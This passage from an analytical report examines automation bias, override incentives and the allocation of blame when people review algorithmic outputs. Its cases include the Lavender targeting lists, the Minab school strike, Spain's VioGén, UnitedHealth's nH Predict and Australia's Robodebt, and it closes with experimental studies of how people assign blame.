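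None of these experiments used trained targeting staff, who have lawyers and colleagues to consult. The experiments show that people often defer to a machine they have no good reason to trust, but the results can't be used to estimate how often military reviewers do.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of a person approving targets in seconds comes from Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers described Lavender, a system that used surveillance data to rate people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, a number that depended on a rating threshold the army could raise or lower.

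According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army approved using Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) also describes the reviewers' role as a rubber stamp.

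The officers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was an obvious error. This check would catch none of the other reported errors, which included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone it had marked. By Douer and Meyer's formula, an officer who approves every man on such a list has a share in the outcome close to zero, even though he is formally the one who approves the targets.

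Much of the killing resulted from policies that commanders chose, which would have led to the deaths of many families even if Lavender's list had been perfectly accurate. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and in several cases more than 100 for a senior commander. The army often used unguided bombs and struck people in their homes at night, after another program alerted it that a target had arrived there.

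The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The army stated what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts of the verification could be true. But they contradict each other on whether the system identified people as militants. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect Lavender, but six people with direct experience gave broadly consistent accounts, including of their own conduct.

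### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After hearing of attacks on Tehran, teachers had begun phoning parents to collect their children, but many parents had not arrived before the missile hit.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by October 2016 and that the school had a football pitch by 2017. The school also had a website.

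Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed lists 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Albergotti gives more than 150, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* over 160, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) over 170. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 on 11 March. The count of 156 is probably closer to the truth, because it is based on a breakdown of the victims and the early figures came out while rescuers were still identifying remains.

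Iranian media began reporting a strike on a girls' school at 1:47 pm, more than two hours after the first missiles, and another strike followed at about 2:30 pm. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructed the attack partly with Sky News, argued that US forces had a chance to reassess the target before they struck again. If so, the people in charge had more time to check the target than the speed of the opening barrage suggests.

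### Conflicting accounts of the mistake

Critics at first blamed AI, partly because of reports that US forces had used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven. Sources who spoke to Albergotti in March, including former military officials, blamed people. They said the US targeted the base deliberately and would have listed it long before the war. According to them, analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. heise online also reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the target.

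A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, summarised by The Decoder, found that one analyst noticed the changes in 2019, which complicates the claim that analysts saw nothing. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting.

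Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

In July, CNN gave a more damaging account, reporting that military intelligence systems had warned users that the target information was out of date and that the users had gone ahead anyway. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, relays the story and attributes the decision to bypass the warnings to senior commanders. Press TV has an obvious interest in blaming them, but the underlying report is CNN's.

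In September, Bloomberg reported that officials called the strike a "cascade of preventable failures". President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air attack in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. The officials also mentioned gaps in the information about the site, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI. According to Bloomberg, staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Palantir denied that this was the system's task. Keating reports that the company has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The change shows that Palantir could build such a check, but it doesn't establish who was responsible for the check in February.

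In CNN's account, people overrode a machine's warning, while in Bloomberg's, they showed a form of automation bias by waiting for a warning that their machine did not give. Both could be true, because the intelligence databases and Maven are separate systems with different users, and someone looking only at one would not have seen a warning in the other. But the two accounts have very different implications for blame. A commander who saw that the data were old and struck anyway had effective control and misused it, whereas a planner who saw an entry with no warning had much less control.

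### Who has answered for the strike

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle which account is right. It is a type of administrative investigation that can lead to discipline, and investigators have interviewed service members who took part in the strike. CNN reported that a separate review of the intelligence was delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

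On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) adds that the administration had still not admitted carrying out the strike, although Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible. As of early December, there was no public sign that the report had been released or that anyone had been disciplined.

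A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September, before the Pentagon did, that it had reasonable grounds to believe the US had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the missiles hit their intended target, and that US forces had acted recklessly because they knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. According to Lawfare, an honest mistake in selecting a target is not a complete legal defense. Forces that fail to keep their lists of protected sites up to date may breach the laws of war, and individuals who were reckless enough may be guilty of a crime.

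### What Minab shows about automation

The public evidence does not show that AI chose the school. An outdated entry in a database that people maintained by hand is enough to explain the strike. The same kind of error happened without AI in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address, so a check against protected sites did not flag the target. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others the following year.

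A slower review might not have saved the school. Staff had examined the building several times in the years before the war, when they had no list of 1,000 targets to get through, and had left the entry unchanged. According to Albergotti, reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Half an hour is enough time to find a school's website, but a reviewer would first have to think of looking outside the file.

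Automation probably made the error more likely to kill. Maven let US forces act on a long list at once, so they relied on many old entries being accurate on the same day. Even if the software works perfectly, when 1% of the entries are out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets will hit about one wrong site, and one that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten. Striking more targets in a day also leaves less time to notice the first mistake before repeating it.

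The closest link between the software and the strike is the reported expectation that Maven would catch old data. Reviewers could rely on the platform, the company on the military's data, and commanders on both, so each group could believe that another was checking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this an active responsibility gap, because nobody saw preventing the harm as their own duty. Commanders still had that duty under American doctrine, which requires them to distinguish military from civilian objects whatever software they use.

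The case could also support more automation. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare every entry with public maps and send discrepancies to a person. Such a check would probably have flagged this school. But it would also give reviewers another reason to assume that unflagged entries are safe to approve, so an armed force that adopted it would need to test how often the software misses errors and tell its reviewers.

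### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September, in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had misidentified the cargo after using a chatbot to assess intelligence about it.

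American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, when military aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to four anonymous people familiar with the incident.

It is not publicly known how officials caught the error or exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible but depends on whether the analyst had other evidence about the cargo and failed to look at it. The chatbot may have invented the finding, or the analyst may have misread a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating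 that poor analysts have always passed on conclusions without saying how uncertain they are. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

The ship report was new, whereas the dubious information at Minab was years old, but both looked finished when they reached decision-makers. Everyone who acted on the ship report after the analyst was a human in the loop, but if they all relied on that one false report, they were not independent checks, and ten officers approving the operation would provide little more protection than one. Somebody did eventually go back to the evidence, or came across something that contradicted the report. Intercepting a ship takes time, and forces can call off a boarding party until it reaches the deck, but planners have no chance to correct a mistaken missile strike once the missile has hit.

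## When departing from an algorithm's score is costly for staff

An employee can have the time, skill and information to correct a machine's output and still accept it, because correcting it would be bad for the employee. Police forces, insurers and hospitals usually let staff override their software, but they also set the staff's targets, decide which choices need a written explanation and assign the next day's cases. Each of these can make overriding so unattractive that staff rarely do it.

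### The override threshold

Suppose a case worker thinks there is a probability p that the machine is wrong about a case. If she overrides a machine that was right, the mistake costs her A, for example through a reprimand. If she accepts an output that was wrong, it costs her B. Her expected cost is (1 − p)A if she overrides and pB if she accepts. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when:

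(1 − p)A < pB, or p > A ÷ (A + B)

If overriding a correct output and accepting a wrong one are equally bad for a staff member, she overrides whenever she thinks the algorithm is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a correct output is nine times as bad for her, she needs to be more than 90% sure that the algorithm is wrong. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from overriding and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from accepting, so she accepts an output that she believes is probably wrong.

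Every override takes extra time, even a correct one. The worker has to write a justification and do more work on the case while still meeting her daily quota. If this burden is C, the threshold rises to (A + C) ÷ (A + B). Once C is as large as B, she gains nothing by overriding, even when she is certain that the machine is wrong.

The table sets B at 1 and compares five employers.

| Employer's practice | Threshold for overriding |
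|---|---|
| Penalises both mistakes equally (A = 1) | 50% |
| Penalises wrong overrides nine times as heavily (A = 9) | 90% |
| Penalises both equally, but discovers only one wrong acceptance in nine | 90% |
| Penalises both equally and requires a report on each override (C = 0.5) | 75% |
| Penalises both equally and counts each override against a target (C = 1) | Never |

The third employer may not want to discourage overrides. But its staff face the same incentive as the second employer's, because overriding a score attracts attention and wrongly accepting one usually doesn't.

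Discouraging overrides can be reasonable. Douer and Meyer's students did worse than an accurate system because they departed from it too often. The same formula gives the right threshold for overriding if it counts the harm that each mistake does to everyone. If leaving an endangered woman without protection is 19 times as bad as sending patrols to someone who did not need them, police should raise the risk level whenever the chance that it is too low exceeds 5%. Discouragement becomes a problem when the consequences for the officer push the threshold far above that.

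Few employees are as selfish as the formula assumes. A nurse or police officer who would feel terrible about a preventable death has a much larger B than the personnel rules alone would give them. Employees also seldom know p precisely. The formula is most useful for comparing workplaces, since it identifies what an investigator should ask about: penalties, paperwork, targets, and how often anyone discovers a wrong acceptance.

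### VioGén and domestic violence in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry has used an algorithm called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer takes her statement and fills in a questionnaire. Inside Telecom's *The Algorithm Declared Her Safe, Then Her Husband Took Her Life* describes how the software then compares the answers with past cases and assigns a risk level. For most of the system's history, the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. Women at the higher levels get more police attention, such as patrols.

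Spanish police officers may raise the risk level that software assigns to a domestic violence case if they think the software has underestimated the danger. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports that the auditing group Eticas, which had only limited data, found that officers kept the software's level 95% of the time. Spanish officials later gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

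Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her. An officer entered her answers to 35 yes-or-no questions into the VioGén algorithm, which rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* lists her death among the killings that followed low or negligible risk scores.

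By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. Australia's ABC News later reported a total of 274 killings.

The 247 women were about 0.03% of the 814,000 victims in the system, and even a good predictor will miss many events that rare. If most women receive one of the two lowest risk levels, many of the deaths will occur at those levels even if each woman's risk is small. The ministry says repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15% while VioGén was in use, but policing and the law also changed in those years, so the fall cannot all be credited to the software. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, believes there would be more killings without it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the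 VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the system's performance as reasonable and reports that hardly anyone wants to abolish it.

However, women with low scores were still at some risk. According to the ministry's figures, 14% of women at low risk and 8% of those at negligible risk reported further harm. An officer who sends home seven women rated low risk should expect about one of them to report further harm.

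Outsiders have had trouble testing VioGén. In 2018, Eticas offered to audit it confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not take up the offer, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas instead used interviews with survivors and public court data. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* counts 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported abuse but had not received a risk level that brought police protection. VioGén started four years into that period, so it may never have scored some of them. Eticas also complains that the researchers who helped develop VioGén carried out most of the studies of it.

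### Why officers keep the score

Different kinds of behaviour could explain the 95% figure. Officers may have examined each case and agreed with the software. They may have accepted its score without checking it, which would be automation bias. AlgorithmWatch reports that some officers rely on the software blindly and that few have training in gender-based violence. Or officers may have doubted the score but decided that raising the level was not worth the trouble.

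No public evidence shows that Spanish police punish officers for raising a score. The more likely deterrent is the extra work, because a higher level commits the force to more patrols and checks. Eticas alleges that the system assigns only as many "extreme" scores as the authorities can afford. If that is right, funding affects the rating before any officer sees it.

The score may also reduce the blame officers face if they follow it and are wrong. Susana Pavlou, who directs the Mediterranean Institute of Gender Studies, told reporters that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of assessing the situation themselves. An officer who accepted a low score can point to it after a killing, while one who relied on their own judgement has no such defence. In the formula, the score lowers B, which raises the threshold even though nobody has threatened the officer. This is the reverse of a moral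 crumple zone, because blame shifts from the operator to the machine.

Mistakes that the police accept can also spread to other officials. The journalist Michele Catanzaro reports that a Spanish psychologist received a low risk score after reporting her husband's threats in February 2018, and that a judge, relying partly on that score, refused to bar him from visiting their children. Seven months later he killed both children. The judge had the authority to reach a different conclusion, but would have needed a reason to depart from a police report that presented the danger as low.

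The ministry has changed the system several times. In 2019 it added a separate estimate of homicide risk, because the men most likely to attack again are not always those most likely to kill. In January 2025, VioGén 2 abolished the negligible level, so every woman who reports abuse is now rated at least low risk. This removes the most misleading label but does not change what an officer gains or loses by raising a score.

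### nH Predict and the refusal of care

An American lawsuit explicitly alleges that staff face consequences for departing from an algorithm's output, something that has to be inferred in the case of VioGén. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the taxpayer-funded plans that private insurers offer older Americans as an alternative to the government's own Medicare. The insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which manages care after patients leave hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, and estimates how long the patient will need care and when they should go home.

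In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the estates of dead patients allege that naviHealth told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. They also allege that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, whether or not a patient needed more care. The claim about the target comes from reporting by the medical news site STAT. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that naviHealth's internal documents showed such a target for 2023.

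A 1% target would leave almost no room for judgement. On a projected stay of 20 days, it allows a difference of less than five hours. Managers therefore probably applied it to an average over many patients, if they applied it at all. An employee with 50 such patients would have an allowance of ten days on a projected total of 1,000. Keeping one frail patient in care for ten extra days would use up the whole allowance, unless other patients went home early. The target would also count correct departures from the projection the same as mistaken ones, which makes it a type C cost.

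The complaint describes what happened to the patients. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 July and stopped on 20 July, after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy. His therapist's notes still recorded weakness or paralysis, and the plaintiffs allege that the insurer did not review them. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died at the facility in July 2023. Jackie Martin returned home after a refusal of coverage and died three days later. Carol Clemens went home in January 2024 still unable to walk without help, fell three days later and was soon in hospital with bleeding in the brain.

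This evidence does not establish that the algorithm caused anyone's death. Lokken's family paid for him to stay in the facility until he died, so the refusal cost them money, but he kept his bed. Martin's case is more serious, but a death soon after discharge can have other causes, and no court has ruled on the cause of any of these deaths.

Another patient, Glennette Kell, won an appeal in September 2023. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth had sent her a second refusal the day before and would not tell her which doctor had decided she no longer needed care. If so, a person may have approved the refusal, but the patient had no way to make that person explain it.

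### The 90% error rate

The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on their belief that over 90% of refusals are reversed when patients challenge them. This rate covers only challenged refusals, and patients with strong cases are more likely to challenge. The plaintiffs also say that about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

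Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won over 80% of those appeals. Roughly one refusal in ten was therefore found wrong on appeal, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. These figures cover all insurers and many kinds of treatment, so they do not measure nH Predict's accuracy either.

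The low appeal rate affects staff as well as patients. Suppose an employer penalises wrong refusals and wrong overrides equally, but learns of a wrong refusal only if the patient appeals. If 12% of wrongly refused patients appeal, staff who want to minimise their expected penalty should override the tool only when they are more than 89% sure it is wrong (1 ÷ 1.12). An insurer could get staff to comply almost as reliably this way as by punishing wrong overrides nine times as heavily as wrong refusals.

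### UnitedHealth's reply and the state of the case

UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, including the allegations about the 1% target and the discipline of staff. It admits that it paid for Lokken's care from 1 to 20 July. It says it does not know enough to confirm the circumstances of his death or Martin's and denies those allegations on that basis, which is a standard reply in American courts. It also states that Martin did not appeal.

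Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that speaks for naviHealth. The spokesperson said the tool is "used as a guide" to inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This could be true of the formal procedure even if the allegations about targets are also true. A doctor might sign every refusal under Medicare's criteria while the staff who prepared the case were trying to hit the projected date.

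The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the legal claims because federal law overrides them, and left two based on the insurance contracts. UnitedHealth told patients in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims, so the central question is whether they did. Several states have since passed laws on insurers' use of algorithms, but this case depends on what the company promised.

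In March 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that could settle the dispute about incentives. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers records since November 2017 of performance reviews, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth received an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents (InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Elkins explicitly left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

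The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that the extra refusals were wrong, or that the tool caused them rather than some other change in policy.

The case is still far from a verdict. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved an earlier deadline in September and required the parties to propose new dates for others, so the timetable may slip. Georgetown Law's list of filings up to 18 September includes no ruling on a class action and no judgment.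 Clemens and two other patients have died since their lawyers filed the amended complaint in April 2024, and their estates have taken their places.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Hospital doctors usually have more freedom to reject software than naviHealth's staff allegedly had. For them, the consequence is more likely to be a lawsuit. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctors will absorb legal liability for AI systems as a heat sink absorbs a machine's unwanted heat.

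Usually, software reads a patient's electronic record and recommends a treatment, such as starting insulin for diabetes. The doctor accepts the recommendation or replaces it with their own decision. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer this design, because regulatory approval is cheaper and quicker for a product that supports a decision than for one that makes a diagnosis. NHS England's guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. But the doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and cannot see how it reached its recommendation.

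English law makes the doctor the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer for a defective product must identify and prove the defect, which requires expensive experts if the product is an opaque AI system. The relevant 1987 statute also appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the patient can collect from the hospital because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. A doctor who tries to recover part of the damages from the developer faces the same problems of proof, and the developer's contract may rule out such a claim.

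*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if the hospital pays, and that developers have little reason to improve a product if they are never liable for its errors. Lawton and colleagues add that the hospital's liability depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault. Their article explains why claims would fall on doctors but does not count actual claims, so it warns about how the law would work without showing how often such claims occur.

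Being a liability sink, the person blamed when the machine errs, does not by itself push a doctor towards accepting the machine's advice. If a court would blame the doctor equally for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice, the doctor risks less blame by rejecting any advice that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. That threshold rises only if rejecting the advice is judged more harshly afterwards, which mock-jury studies have tested. Some doctors expect trouble either way. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor predicted that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". Others in the study worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation. Lawton and colleagues think many clinicians in this position will turn the machine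 off.

They would prefer software that gives no recommendation. For the diabetes patient, it could predict blood test results and heart attack risk under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would discuss these predictions and choose. The doctor would still be liable for the choice but would better understand the reasons for it. But a strong prediction can influence a doctor almost as much as a recommendation can, so the difference may be smaller in a busy clinic than in theory.

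### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Some employees cannot override an automated system but must still defend it to the public. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management or in jobs scheduled by software. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles.

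| Role of the AI | Example | What happens when the worker disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags a possible bleed on a scan | The doctor overrides it as part of normal practice |
| Arbiter | Approves or refuses a loan | The banker can do little but must explain the decision |
| Manager | Assigns shifts or ranks job candidates | The worker may depart from it but has to justify doing so |

The bankers, whom Lee and colleagues call "explainers-of-record", are accountable to customers for decisions over which they have almost no effective control. One said that customers ask her, not the system, why they were refused. Another had two clients in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster.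 They thought the system had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to add it.

A recruiting director said that once the AI has made its recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". At a restaurant chain, someone visited every week to check whether the crew was following the scheduling system. One crew member said that they complied for a while after being nagged and then went back to doing what they liked, which suggests that pressure to comply works only while it continues. A supply-chain analyst said that when one person ignores the system's plan, it disrupts everyone else's work. That is a good reason for employers to discourage some overrides, but it applies much more to shared schedules than to a decision about one patient or one loan.

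The study covered 16 people, so it can show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are. Nearly every difference between the roles is also a difference between industries, so doctors may feel free to override the software because of their professional standing rather than how it was set up. The researchers did not interview the employers, who might have described the same rules differently.

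### Employees named as owners of AI agents

Companies now use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and management advisers recommend naming an employee accountable for each one. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group. Of the 29 experts they asked, 72% agreed that responsible governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". The article advises companies to name a human accountable for every decision and also to hold the developers and the company itself responsible, which is much harder than naming someone.

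The same post describes a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, published in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. They found that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions they had not made. Having to explain these decisions often pushed workers to go along with the AI, unless they could keep learning from the people who received the explanations.

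This evidence covers expert opinion and related jobs. It does not show how many companies have named owners for their agents, how many of those owners can stop an agent, or what happened to owners whose agents caused harm. The workload gives some reason for concern. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and its owner spends one minute checking each, a day's checks take more than 33 hours. The owner can check a sample or only the riskiest actions, but will still have to answer for the rest. Naming an owner is useful if that person can pause the agent, limit what it may do and demand changes from its developers without missing their own targets.

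### Robodebt, where the checks disappeared

In the welfare scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's government largely removed the staff who might have overridden the software. From 2016, the software compared the income that people had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

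Averaging annual income across fortnights fails for anyone whose income varies. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and then claimed benefits while unemployed for the other half would average A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. Officers had previously checked such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to the recipients and left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

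Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before it abandoned its method of calculating debts and agreed to refunds. Officers with targets and heavy caseloads might have approved many of the false debts anyway, but some would have noticed when a debt assumed wages for a period in which the person had no job. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. With no case officer's signature on most of the debts, the commission directed its severest criticism at the ministers and senior officials who had set up and defended the scheme.

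## Who people blame when a person and a machine share control

Robodebt left few case officers to blame. When an operator is involved, Elish expects them to get more blame than they deserve. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested similar predictions with vignettes, short fictional stories whose details they can vary. Participants typically read about a death or injury and rate how much they blame each person, machine or company.

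### Cars with two drivers

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about a car with a main driver and a standby driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. In others, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver on scales from 0 to 100.

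When only the standby driver made a mistake, participants rated that driver about 60 points higher than the other. It made no reliable difference whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine. When both made a mistake, participants blamed humans more than machines, but by very different amounts:

| Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
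| 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 389 online workers | Dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 2,000 adults representative of the US | Mock news article | 2.6 |

For the short descriptions and the dilemma, participants also answered a question about who caused the death, and those figures combine both ratings. The largest online study included cars with two human or two machine drivers.

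Participants blamed the machine less when a human shared the driving. They gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame for hitting the pedestrian, but gave a car that made the same mistake only 59.5 if a human on standby had also failed to act. Some leniency is reasonable because a company that provides a standby driver has taken a precaution, though it is a real precaution only if a person can do the job.

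Awad and colleagues conclude that juries might be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. Their representative sample only weakly supports this conclusion. Participants in that sample read the same kind of article as the 375 online workers, but the gap was 2.6 points instead of 10.7, so the result probably depends on who takes part. The smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and 33 of 40 demographic groups leaned the same way, but it is too small to predict much about a verdict.

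### Blame after a handover

Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, studied crashes that happened after a car's AI had told the driver to take over. Thirty people eligible for American juries each read 16 crash reports and rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5, and every crash averaged below 28. This was a very large effect, 2.5 standard deviations from an even split (Cohen's d = 2.5). A second group of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers and averaged 12.5, and a third group of 30 compared the driver with the company that created the AI and averaged 15.4. Avery calls this tendency to fault the person who receives control "fumble bias".

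Calling it a bias assumes that the participants were wrong. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the driver was sensible. In others, the driver had been in control for only moments, in a rainstorm, and had rarely driven the car before. Participants still blamed the driver heavily in those cases, which is better evidence of bias.

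Avery's experiment on bail, with 130 participants, makes a fairer comparison. In the scenario, a judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The defendant cannot pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dismissed, and researchers later suspect racial bias. Participants placed fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser). The average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert (d = 0.41), so they blamed the judge more in the AI version, even though the judge did the same thing in both. They also rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, against 50 for the human expert. Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of doing wrong, and that when the adviser is an AI, they see only the operator that way.

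In a follow-up with 80 people, the effect disappeared among the half who also read about research on how handovers disadvantage the person who takes over. Their average was 49.4, almost an even split, compared with 38.3 for the others. However, the text told them that handovers set people up to fail, so some may have given the answer it suggested. In a real trial, the other side could call an expert to dispute the research.

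### A fatal triage error

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments about Astra, a fictional system that ranks hospital patients by urgency. Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the nurse who operated Astra, the IT staff who designed it, the hospital board that commissioned it, and Astra itself.

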